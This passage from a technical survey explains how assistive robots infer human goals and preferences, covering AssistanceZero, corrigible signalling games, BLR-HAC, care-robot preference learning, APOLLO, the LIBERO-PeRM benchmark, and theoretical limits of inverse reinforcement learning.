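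Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained robot and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extended 0.3 to 0.5 points either side of these averages, so the ranking is fairly clear even with so few people. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). This count leaves out movement and does not measure how much time they saved.

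The robot's ability to learn from corrections impressed participants most. In one case described on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the robot had built the stone walls one block too high. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the robot helped remove the rest.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how one broken block can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the top row of the wall belongs there, and that a human has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a block in that row if the row belongs and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. After seeing one break, the robot's belief that the row is wrong rises from 10 to 69 per cent. Removing the next block in the row now earns $0.69 - 0.31 = 0.38$ on average, so the robot starts removing blocks. The network only had to learn from its practice houses that the top of a wall is usually level, and from its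 practice partner that people seldom break blocks they want to keep, so it needed no hand-written rule for corrections.

Participants copied a blueprint that the researchers gave them, so the study tests whether the robot can infer a precise goal that the person can always see. Someone who designs a house while building it would give the robot less consistent evidence.

### When a literal reading leaves the human powerless

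A robot that expects its teammate to build as if alone can be impossible to steer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a much smaller building game. The game starts with two stacked blocks. The human adds a block, then the robot adds another, and each can go on top or at the side. The human wants either a "wide" structure, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a "tall" one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

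Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 25 per cent in the wide structure. A human who wants it and ignores the robot must build at the side, while one who wants the tall structure could begin with either block. If the human builds at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.40$$

The robot still favours the tall structure and puts its block on top. If the human builds on top instead, that rules out the wide structure, and the robot completes the tall one by building at the side. The human has no move that leads to the wide structure. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational one. This happens whenever the initial belief is below one third.

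The robot should instead assume that the human takes its reaction into account. Someone who wants the tall structure does best to start by placing a block on top, because the robot then responds correctly. The robot can therefore infer that a block at the side means the human wants the wide structure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

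The remedy can make the robot less accurate if the human isn't signalling. In the example, the literal robot always builds the tall structure and is right 75 per cent of the time. The robot that expects signals is always right when people signal, but if they pick at random between equally good first blocks, it misreads half of those who want the tall structure and its success rate drops to 62.5 per cent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot still gives people more control, since a person who knows how it reads their actions can get either structure. They tested the method by calculation, without human participants, so it is not yet known whether people would find the signals.

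AssistanceZero instead learns to interpret people's behavior from a human model fitted to recordings. Half of those recordings show people building with an assistant, so if those people signalled their goals, the robot had some chance of learning to recognize the signals.

### Steering the teammate towards a revealing choice

AssistanceZero's search values information only through the reward it brings later. A planner can also look for it directly. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, define a *critical decision point* as a state in which different goals call for different next actions. Their robot scores each state by how much the predicted actions disagree:

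$$M = \sum_{i<j} D(p_i, p_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability distribution over the human's actions in that state if the human has goal $i$, averaged over the different ways to reach the goal, and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. The probabilities can also depend on what has happened in the task so far.

They tested this in a kitchen with 30 recipes, where a human and a robot take turns. If the human's actions so far fit both oatmeal and a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which is useful for either. This leaves the human with the steps that differ. When the human then reaches for sugar instead of salt, the robot concludes that they want the parfait and fetches a glass. By doing steps that many recipes share, the robot helps while gathering evidence about which one the human wants.

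Ghose and colleagues trained a network to estimate the goal from a sequence of actions, using 10,000 valid sequences for each recipe. It identified the recipe in 84 per cent of held-out test sequences. In simulation and on physical robots, the method inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives they tested. However, the kitchen is symbolic. Every action succeeds, takes the same time and is fully visible, and the human never changes the recipe halfway through.

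Timing matters because a wrong guess can do more harm than a late one. *MindZero* (2026) uses a grid-world construction task in which a helper has to work out which two blocks a person wants to join. It measures how much the helper speeds the person up, and notes large penalties when the helper commits to the wrong goal and later has to change course.

### From blocks to a robot with a body

In the building game, the network receives the exact type of every block, the position of both players, and which of them last changed each cell. A household robot would have to work all this out from camera images, with parts of the scene hidden, and might mistake an accidental knock for a deliberate action. The search also relies on knowing exactly what each action does. This works in the game because a block always stays where a player puts it, but a real object such as a mug can slip. Nearly every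 mistake in the game loses one point and takes one more action to undo, so a policy that is right 60 per cent of the time is useful, but it might not be if mistakes could break things.

Adding movement to the same network may not be the best way to close this gap. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) argues that high-level reasoning and motor control compete when one network has to learn both from limited robot data. In its design, a model that interprets images and language chooses the task, and a second model controls the movements. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action for a similar reason, although all its outputs share one network.

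The robot in the building game also starts with a lot of information. It has practised on thousands of games in which its teammate always wants a house. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) reserves its highest level of proactive help for robots that start with neither the goal nor the human's policy. AssistanceZero starts with one of the two, because its designers supply a model of how the human acts.

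Outside the game, goals aren't grids of blocks, and people revise them. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed $\theta$ with a set of goals in plain language that can grow and shrink during a conversation. A language model proposes candidate sets of goals and compares them in pairs, judging which fits the conversation better. The method keeps the candidates with a high enough win rate. The researchers tested it on shopping, coding and a simulated household robot, with language models playing the users and doing most of the scoring. At least one version of the method matched or beat a system that simply read the whole conversation.

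A separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions shows that the difficulty lies in coming up with the right candidate. The pairwise method picked the right answer every time it was among the candidates, but when the language model had to come up with the candidates itself, the method was right 33 per cent of the time, about the same as simpler methods. AssistanceZero does not have this problem, because every possible house is some arrangement of ten block types on the grid.

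## Adapting assistive and household robots to one user

A household robot may work with the same person for years, but it gets only a few clues each day about that person's preferences. If it starts with no information about people, its user has to correct it repeatedly. A large model trained on data from many other people makes better first guesses, but retraining it after every correction takes a lot of computation. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) presents BLR-HAC, a method that uses a large model for the first guess and a very small one to learn from corrections.

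### A large model for the first guess, a small one for corrections

The test task is a simplified version of loading a dishwasher or filling a cupboard. The person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if it's in the wrong place. Each location holds only one object, and they continue until every object has a location.

The small model is a table of scores, $\hat\theta$, with a row for each object and a column for each location. When the person picks up a mug, the robot chooses the location with the highest score in the mug's row. With 25 objects and 25 locations, the table holds 625 scores.

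A *transformer*, the type of neural network used in most language models, fills in the table at the start, using a short history of what the person picked up and where it ended up. Newman and colleagues trained it on 1,000 simulated people whose preferences fell into four clusters, so it could learn which placements tend to go together. During training it had to predict each placement through such a table, so its output can serve as the starting point for the small model.

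After each placement, the robot updates the table with the formula

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,\phi_h(a_h)\cdot\left[\phi_r(a_c) - \phi_r(a_r)\right]$$

Here $a_h$ is the object the person picked, $a_r$ the location the robot chose, $a_c$ the location after any correction, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The functions $\phi_h$ and $\phi_r$ turn an object or a location into a list of zeros with a single 1, so the formula changes at most two cells of the table, both in that object's row. The update subtracts $\alpha$ from the score of $a_r$ and adds $\alpha$ to the score of $a_c$. If the two locations are the same, the scores don't change. Losey and colleagues' update for a push on a robot arm has the same form.

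For example, suppose the mug's scores are 2.0 for the top shelf, 1.4 for the middle shelf and 0.3 for the bottom shelf. The robot puts the mug on the top shelf and the person moves it to the middle one. With $\alpha = 1$, the top shelf's score falls to 1.0 and the middle shelf's rises to 2.4, so the next mug goes on the middle shelf.

Newman and colleagues describe this as online logistic regression, but the printed formula is a simplification. A full logistic regression step would first turn the scores into probabilities, here 58, 32 and 11 per cent, then raise the middle shelf's score by 0.68 and lower those of the top and bottom shelves by 0.58 and 0.11. It would make larger updates after surprising corrections and small ones even when the robot was right, whereas the printed formula makes updates only after mistakes, and always by the same amount.

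A correction changes only the table row for the object that the person moved. In the paper's illustration, a person corrects the placement of a blue object, and the robot then places a similar object correctly. The table has no entry for colour, so the update alone can't produce this result. The transformer must connect the two objects, having learned from its training population that people who want one on the bottom shelf usually want the other there too.

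### Accuracy and computation

The researchers first measured how often each model chose the right location for 100 new simulated people, without updating any model's weights. They compared models that predicted the location directly with models that had to go through a table:

| Model | 5 objects | 10 objects | 25 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, direct | 41.3% | 21.5% | 9.6% |
| Simple linear model, through a table | 66.5% | 51.8% | 28.9% |
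| Transformer, direct | 72.9% | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Transformer, through a table | 77.1% | 67.3% | 41.2% |

With 25 objects, the table helped more than the transformer did, partly because the simulated people also chose locations from a table of object-location scores. The small model could therefore represent every preference in the test. Real people can have preferences that a table of locations can't express. Newman and colleagues mention someone who loads large dishes before small ones to fit more in, which is a preference about order.

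The models then adapted over 20 episodes with the same person. BLR-HAC did about as well as a transformer retrained between episodes. A table that started without any training never caught up in the larger settings.

An update takes about 400 million arithmetic operations for the transformer and $2 \times O \times L$ for BLR-HAC, where $O$ and $L$ are the numbers of objects and locations. With 25 of each, BLR-HAC needs 1,250 operations, or 320,000 times fewer. This reduction is meant to keep the robot from standing idle while it learns. But an ordinary laptop can do 400 million operations in a fraction of a second, so the reduction would matter mainly with a much larger model or a very weak processor.

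When the simulated person switched to a different preference after ten episodes, BLR-HAC's accuracy dropped less than that of the other two models, but with 25 objects it recovered more slowly than the retrained transformer. The researchers suspect that the transformer makes better use of the larger amount of data. The table probably also slows recovery, because correcting one object leaves the other 24 rows unchanged.

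The simulated people correct every mistake immediately. A real person may be too busy to move a misplaced bowl. The formula then makes no change, so the robot puts the bowl in the wrong place again the next day.

### Inferring what a care user minds

A person who needs help eating may not be able to take the spoon and show the robot a better way. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) therefore try to infer preferences from how the user moves during care, without asking questions or waiting for corrections.

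They use Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for care robots, and test three tasks. In *feeding*, a robot arm brings small pieces of food to the user's mouth. *Drinking* is similar but also requires the arm to rotate. In *bed bathing*, the robot wipes along the user's arm and has to keep touching it. The user and the robot have different reward functions:

$$r_H = r_{\text{task}} + \phi_{\text{pref}}(\xi; w), \qquad r_R = r_{\text{task}} + \phi_{\text{pref}}(\xi; \hat w)$$

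The user and the robot both receive the task reward, for example when food reaches the mouth. A second reward term scores how the robot did the task over the trajectory $\xi$. The user has the true preference weights $w$, and the robot uses its estimate $\hat w$.

The researchers created four simulated users by giving different weights to penalties for spilled food, contact with the wrong part of the body, and force above about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

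| Simulated user | Spilled food | Contact in the wrong place | Strong force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes spills and strong force | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Dislikes force above all | 1 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Has few demands | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Dislikes spills above all | 10 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The paper describes the last user as insensitive to force, although that user's reward weights contact in the wrong place as heavily as the reward of the user who dislikes force most. Each simulated user is a reinforcement learning agent that trains alongside the robot, learning to move in ways that increase its own reward.

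Two additional components support the robot's policy. One is a *motion predictor*, which uses the recent joint positions of both robot and user to forecast the user's next movements. It predicts ten steps ahead at the start of a 200-step episode, when the arm still has far to go, and five steps ahead in the second half. The policy takes the forecast as an extra input, so the robot can aim for where the user's mouth will be.

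The other component estimates the preference weights. At regular intervals during training, it takes recorded episodes and draws many sets of weights, favouring those under which the recorded behaviour would score well. It combines the result with its earlier estimates and adds the estimated preference reward to the robot's own reward. The amount added depends on how often the robot completes the task, so the robot learns to deliver food before it learns to do so gently.

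The recorded episodes show the robot's behaviour as well as the user's, so they are ambiguous evidence about the user's preferences. Early in training, for example, a clumsy arm may keep dropping food even if the user dislikes spills. Qin and colleagues rely on the episodes becoming more consistent as both policies improve.

### Results in simulated care

For the feeding task, the researchers averaged the results over the four users. They compared their method with the standard algorithm PPO trained on the task reward alone, and with PPO when robot and user shared the user's full reward:

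| Robot | User's reward | Spill penalty | Wrong-place penalty | Strong-force penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward only | 109.1 | −2.67 | −1.42 | −4.65 | 98.8% |
| PPO, user's full reward | 116.0 | −0.41 | −0.76 | −2.10 | 100% |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 118.7 | −0.65 | −0.47 | −0.32 | 100% |

A robot that had to estimate the user's preference earned a slightly higher reward than one trained on the true preference. Most of this gain came from the motion predictor. The reward was 118.2 with the predictor but no preference estimate, and adding the estimate raised it by only 0.4.

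Adding the estimate seemed to change how the robot fed the user. The spill penalty fell from 2.90 to 0.65, and the strong-force penalty from 4.64 to 0.32. The force comparison is less certain because plain PPO has a strong-force penalty of 18.58 in the same set of results, exactly four times the figure in the main results. Some of these numbers may be sums over the four users instead of averages.

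The method also helped with the other tasks. In bed bathing, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for PPO. In drinking, success rose from 90 to 100 per cent and the spill penalty fell from 53 to 16.5. The researchers repeated the feeding task with four kinds of robot, and the method succeeded every time with each.

Because the users are simulated, their true weights are known, but Qin and colleagues report rewards and penalties instead of the error in the estimated weights. The results therefore show that the robot's behaviour suited the users, but not how accurately it learned what they wanted.

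The method also needs far more experience than a patient could provide. Training took about 12 hours for feeding and up to 24 for the other tasks, and the simulated user took part in every episode. BLR-HAC does its lengthy training with other people first, then needs only one correction at a time from the new user. A robot would probably need to split its training in a similar way before it could learn a real person's care preferences.

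### Where things go and what to leave out

A tidying robot can learn where a user wants things from earlier arrangements of the room. Several systems give these arrangements to a language model, which can also draw on general knowledge about household objects. TidyBot infers a general rule from one example arrangement. APRICOT combines the user's earlier arrangements with the current scene, and asks questions if the preference is still unclear. ContextSortLM also uses earlier arrangements and the objects already on the shelves.

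All three systems try to find a location for every object, but sometimes the user doesn't want an object in the room's arrangement. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) adds "unplaced" to the list of possible locations. Its system, APOLLO, can then learn from the user's past arrangements which objects to leave out.

APOLLO stores a small model for each user in each room. The model has a list of 32 numbers for every object and further lists for every surface. It learns these from scratch using five earlier arrangements of the same room. To get more practice from so few examples, the training program removes up to six objects from an arrangement and has the model predict where they belong, with up to eight such exercises per arrangement. The score for putting object $x$ on surface $s$ is

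$$\text{score}(x,s) = E_o(x)\cdot\left(E_s(s) + c_s + \alpha_s\, g\right) + b_s$$

$E_o(x)$ and $E_s(s)$ are the stored lists for the object and the surface. $c_s$ is the average of the lists for the objects already on that surface, and $g$ summarises the whole room. The number $\alpha_s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the whole room matters for that surface, and $b_s$ raises or lowers the surface's score for every object. If a user has always kept mugs with tea, a mug gets a high score for whichever shelf holds the tea today.

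The model converts the scores to probabilities. If the two most likely options are too close together, APOLLO uses a language model with the ContextSortLM prompts to choose the placement. Suppose the small model gives a vase a 42 per cent chance of belonging on the shelf, 40 per cent of being left out and 18 per cent of belonging on the table. The gap between the top two is 0.02, below the 0.05 threshold that Collin and Ayub use in their larger test, so APOLLO uses the language model. If the probabilities were 50, 35 and 15 per cent, the robot would put the vase on the shelf without using the language model.

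APOLLO therefore leaves an object out because it predicts that the user wants it left out, never because it is unsure. When both models are unsure, the robot acts on the language model's answer without checking with the user.

### How well the small model and the language model work together

Collin and Ayub first tested only object placement, using PARSEC, an existing collection of arrangements by 72 users. APOLLO chose the right surface for 61 per cent of objects. The small model alone and ContextSortLM both reached 59 per cent, a version of APRICOT reached 53 per cent and a version of TidyBot reached 44 per cent. The APRICOT version couldn't ask the user anything, so its result is weak evidence about the value of asking.

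No existing collection included objects that users wanted to leave out, so the researchers had a language model invent one. It played 30 users with ten styles of organising, such as keeping everything within low reach, covering every surface, or displaying only a select few things. Each user arranged five rooms six times. These are the average accuracies:

| System | All decisions | Objects that belong somewhere | Objects to leave out |
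|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Small model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

A robot that never placed anything would score 100 per cent in the last column and zero in the one before it, so the small model's 56 per cent may partly reflect a tendency to leave too much out. The language model more often places things it should leave out. Combining the two gives a better balance but raises overall accuracy by only one point over the small model alone. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying different values on predictions that both models had already made. If those predictions came from the test cases, the choice of thresholds could account for this gain.

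The small model takes well under a thousandth of a second per case, while the language model takes about 20 seconds in the larger test. Collin and Ayub estimate that APOLLO was 1.8 times as fast as the language model alone in that test and 4.3 times as fast on PARSEC. They assume the language model's time is proportional to the number of objects it has to decide about. On PARSEC, the language model handled 23 per cent of the objects, but they were spread over 62 per cent of the scenes. If a request takes almost as long for one object as for several, APOLLO would be only about 1.6 times as fast on PARSEC.

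APOLLO's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point when two of the ten objects in view were already in the wrong place, compared with 1.4 points for ContextSortLM. It did worse in rooms with more complex furniture. In the most complex third of rooms, it left out 38 per cent of the objects it should have left out, compared with 51 per cent in the simplest third.

Collin and Ayub caution that their invented users are not a substitute for real ones. A clutter-loving user generated by a language model is likely to be more consistent than a real person who loves clutter.

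### Carrying out a preference stated in words

The rearrangement tests only required the robot to choose the right shelf, because the simulated object then arrived there instantly or the test ended with the prediction. A physical robot could identify the preference correctly and still drop the mug or put it down the wrong way round. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests execution separately. The benchmark gives the robot the preference in words, so it measures whether the robot can satisfy a known preference, not whether it can infer one from past behaviour.

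The robots in this test are simulated arms controlled by *vision-language-action models*. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction as input and produces movements as output. The instruction has two parts, a task such as putting a mug on the table and a preference about how to do it. The benchmark has 37 preferences in three categories:

| Category | What it affects | Preferences |
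|---|---|---|
| Motion (8) | The path and speed of the movement | Speed up; slow down; avoid sudden acceleration; keep away from a certain object; stay close to the ground; move straight; move higher; rotate while moving |
| Skill (14) | How the robot handles an object | Pick it up by the handle, from the front, from the left, right or back edge, from the left, right or horizontal side, or from the top at an angle; push, drag or throw it; rotate it or lay it down when placing it |
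| User profile (15) | Which object or place the robot chooses | Green, red, yellow or blue objects; bigger or smaller ones; boxed, bottled or canned ones; dairy products, sweet drinks or sour sauces; food and drink in the upper drawer; kitchenware in the middle drawer; a double portion |

Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in a real household. The averages were 9.3 out of 10 for motion, 8.5 for skill and 7.7 for user profiles.

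Li and colleagues count 312 tasks, where a task is one instruction in one scene with one preference or none. Of these, 100 test single preferences, 100 test how learning improves with more data and carries over to new scenes, 64 test pairs of preferences and 48 test conflicts. Another set of prompts reuses these tasks but only hints at the preference. In one prompt, the mug has just come out of the microwave, which implies that the robot should hold it by the handle.

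### How the benchmark scores satisfaction

For each attempt, the benchmark records whether the robot completed the task and gives a label $d_n$ of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it satisfied the preference. For motion preferences, the software computes this from measurements such as the distance between the arm and the object to avoid. For skill preferences it also uses a model that inspects images, for example to see where the gripper holds the mug. For user profiles it checks which objects the robot handled. The satisfaction score over $N$ attempts is

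$$\text{SA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[G(\tau_n)\right] d_n$$

where $\mathbb{I}[G(\tau_n)]$ is 1 if the robot completed the task in attempt $n$ and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a robot completes three of four attempts, with labels of 1, 3/4 and 1/4. In the failed attempt, it holds the mug perfectly by the handle but drops it before reaching the table. Its success rate is 75 per cent and its satisfaction score is $(1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/4$, or 50 per cent. The failed attempt scores zero however well the robot followed the preference. This makes sense for a user who wants the mug on the table, but it means that poor motor skills can cause a low satisfaction score. Dividing the satisfaction score by the success rate helps to separate the causes, since it gives the average label among completed attempts, here 67 per cent.

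### Untrained following and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues first tested six existing models without any training on preferences. The strongest, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed 97.6 per cent of tasks when there was no preference. With a skill preference it completed all of them but had a satisfaction score of only 25 per cent. With a motion preference it completed 97.5 per cent and scored 24.4 per cent. Both satisfaction scores are a quarter of the success rate, which is what would result if every completed attempt had earned the label 1/4. The robot apparently did the task in its usual way regardless of the preference.

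With user profiles, both figures were 19.1 per cent. The success rate drops because picking the wrong object now seems to count as failing the task, even though, by the benchmark's definition, a preference should not change the goal. If a user who likes red objects asks for a cup and the robot fetches the blue one, it is hard to say whether the robot failed the task or ignored a preference.

The paper also reports an overall satisfaction score of 37.9 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$. This can't be the average of its scores in the three categories because it is higher than all of them, so the category results are a better guide.

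The researchers then trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on demonstrations, using a technique called LoRA that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They compared training on preference tasks alone, on a mixture of preference tasks and ordinary ones, and on ordinary tasks followed by preference tasks:

| Training | Success, no preference | Success, with preference | Satisfaction | Satisfaction when the prompt gives the preference through context |
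|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tasks only | – | 85.0% | 82.5% | 42.6% |
| Mixture | 91.0% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 70.1% |
| Ordinary tasks, then preference tasks | 52.3% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |

Demonstrations taught the robot to follow preferences in scenes it had practised. But when it trained on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, it completed only about half of the ordinary tasks. A household robot that learned its user's wishes this way might get worse at its other tasks. Training on a mixture of the two avoided most of this loss and made the robot better at understanding hints, but success with motion preferences fell from 90 to 67 per cent.

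Each result comes from ten tests of a single trained model, so the reported variation doesn't show how much the results would change with retraining.

### New layouts, combined preferences and conflicts

Li and colleagues tested the robot trained only on preference tasks in a layout it hadn't seen, keeping the tasks and preferences the same. Success fell from 85.0 to 37.5 per cent and satisfaction from 82.5 to 28.4. Among completed attempts, the average satisfaction label fell from 97 to 76 per cent. Most of the drop in satisfaction therefore came from failing the task, though the robot also followed the preference less well when it succeeded. Results were lower still when both the task and the layout were new.

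These losses add to any errors in identifying the preference. If a robot in a new room identified its user's preference 80 per cent of the time and satisfied a known preference 28 per cent of the time, it would do what the user wanted in about 22 per cent of attempts, not counting successes by chance.

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over five layouts worked better than recording them all in two. Adding demonstrations of the same scenes without any preference also helped, probably because comparing the two kinds showed which parts of the behaviour were due to the preference. A family that teaches a robot to carry cups slowly might get better results by also showing it how to carry them when speed doesn't matter.

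People usually have more than one preference at a time. After learning two preferences separately, the robot scored 25 per cent when it had to satisfy both together. Separating a combined pair was harder. After training on one preference alone and on the pair, the robot had to satisfy the other preference alone. It completed 37.5 per cent of these tasks, but its satisfaction score was zero. This is a problem for learning from real users, because someone who shows a robot how they set the table will usually demonstrate all their preferences at once.

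Li and colleagues also gave the robot pairs of contradictory preferences. They scored it on whichever preference it satisfied better, so it could get a full score by following only one. Satisfaction still fell from 63.4 to 47.8 per cent. The robot did not clearly favour either preference, and it sometimes failed tasks it could have completed by following either one.

In other tests the preference was incompatible with the task. The robot completed the task in 33.3 per cent of these trials, followed the preference in 29.2 per cent and did neither in 37.5 per cent. These percentages correspond to 8, 7 and 9 trials out of 24, so the first two may differ by only one trial. The benchmark counts completing the task as the right response. A real user might prefer the robot to stop and ask, but the robot had no option to ask.

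## What behaviour cannot reveal about a preference

The robots in the last set of tests received each preference in words. A robot that instead infers preferences from behaviour can make mistakes that more observation will not correct. Two people who want different things may act in the same way, and a robot with a wrong model of how people choose may misinterpret every choice it observes.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

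Suppose one cook gets a reward of 1 for each soup delivered. A second cook gets the same reward but also enjoys seeing the pot full and is sorry to see it emptied. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express differences of this kind as *potential shaping*:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives every state a number. If it is 0.5 while the pot is full and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9, the second cook gains an extra 0.45 for filling the pot. The cook loses 0.5 for emptying it at the next step, which discounting reduces to 0.45. The two amounts cancel, and they still cancel if the pot stays full longer, because each extra step subtracts 0.05 before discounting. Both cooks therefore behave identically, and the robot can't find out that one of them enjoys a full pot.

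Skalse and Abate prove that only two other changes preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. One multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. For example, suppose high heat burns the soup one time in ten. A cook who values good soup at 2 and burnt soup at −8 gets an average of 1 from high heat, and so does a cook who values both at 1. On a stove that burns the soup half the time, the first cook would average −3 and turn the heat down, while the second would still average 1 and have no reason to. A robot that had mistaken one cook's values for the other's would make no mistakes until it moved to the second stove, where it would make many.

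Watching the person in more kitchens can resolve such ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that optimal behaviour across a wide enough range of environments determines everything about the rewards except their overall level and scale.

Under the Boltzmann rule, the robot also can't separate the scale of the weights from the rationality parameter $\beta$. A robot that serves one person can ignore this, since the scale doesn't change that person's trade-offs, but it matters when two people disagree. Suppose one teammate picks tomatoes 73 per cent of the time and another picks onions 88 per cent of the time. If both have a $\beta$ of 1, the onion lover's preference is twice as strong. If the onion lover has a $\beta$ of 2, the preferences are equally strong and the onion lover makes fewer mistakes.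 The robot could estimate each person's $\beta$ from a practice task with a known reward, as long as people choose as carefully in that task as they do when following their own wishes. Even then, someone has to decide how to weigh one person against the other. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, point out that reward learning does not settle whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

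### Preferences and irrationality

All of this assumes that people pursue their preferences fairly competently. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a robot could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and blind spots. The robot sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

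A cook who always fetches tomatoes may like them and choose well, hate them and reliably pick the worst available action, or have no preference and fetch them by reflex. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, if only by ignoring the reward and always producing the same policy. More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly. They also borrow a theorem from work on corrupted rewards. Whatever the robot does, some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out would give it at least half the largest possible loss.

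Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails in two ways. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

Their first argument concerns explanations that are too simple. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour is enough to reproduce the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra instructions turn the policy into a complete explanation. One such explanation gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Another combines zero reward with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Both are close to the shortest explanation possible. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies.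 Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with evidence about human judgement, but offer it as a conjecture.

A robot that accepted the first of these explanations would predict its teammate's behaviour perfectly but still help badly. If the cook always forgets to turn off the stove, the reward function gives a high score for leaving it on, and a robot trying to maximise that score might turn the stove back on.

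The other argument is that if $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, which describes a person who has the opposite wishes and acts against them. The second program needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so the two are nearly the same length. Even a small difference could matter. If each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, a gap of ten bits favours the shorter program by about 1,000 to 1. But the sensible person's program isn't guaranteed to be the shorter one. That depends on the programming language, and choosing a language because it favours sensible people would itself introduce the missing assumption.

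Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and often agree. A small set of these assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. Even a very weak assumption rules out the tomato hater. In the Boltzmann rule, a person who favours worse actions has a negative $\beta$, so the robot only has to assume that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

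All the methods described so far make some assumption of this kind, so the argument does not refute them, but their conclusions about preferences depend on the accuracy of their human models. The argument matters less for a robot that only needs to anticipate its partner. The lemma of Yu and colleagues, for instance, requires a reward function that reproduces the partner's behaviour, whether or not it is the true one.

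### When the human model is slightly wrong

No human model is exactly right, so Hong and colleagues study how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred preference. Their results are partly discouraging and partly encouraging. Their robot picks the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the observed actions most probable under its assumed human policy, $\tilde\pi$. The person's actual parameters are $\theta^*$, and their actual policy is $\pi^*$. The researchers measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

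The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. Whatever model of the person the robot assumes and whatever actions it observes, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, in every state and under every reward, but whose true parameters are far from the robot's estimate. The squared error is more than half the largest possible, even though the observed actions are the ones this person is most likely to take.

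In one example from the paper, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the robot's model assumes that parameters near 1 favour high numbers and parameters near 0 favour low ones. This person's parameter is almost 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that they seldom choose from it, so their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts. If the robot happens to see only a choice from that interval, it concludes that the parameter is close to 1. Hong and colleagues stress how contrived this is, since the bias has to affect exactly the choice the robot happens to see.

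The encouraging theorem limits the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side averages the model's error over the states the person actually visits, so halving that error halves the bound. The theorem requires the data to single out one best value of $\theta$ when the robot has the right model. It also requires both policies to be *strongly log-concave* in $\theta$, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least $c$ as $\theta$ changes. Roughly speaking, once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further.

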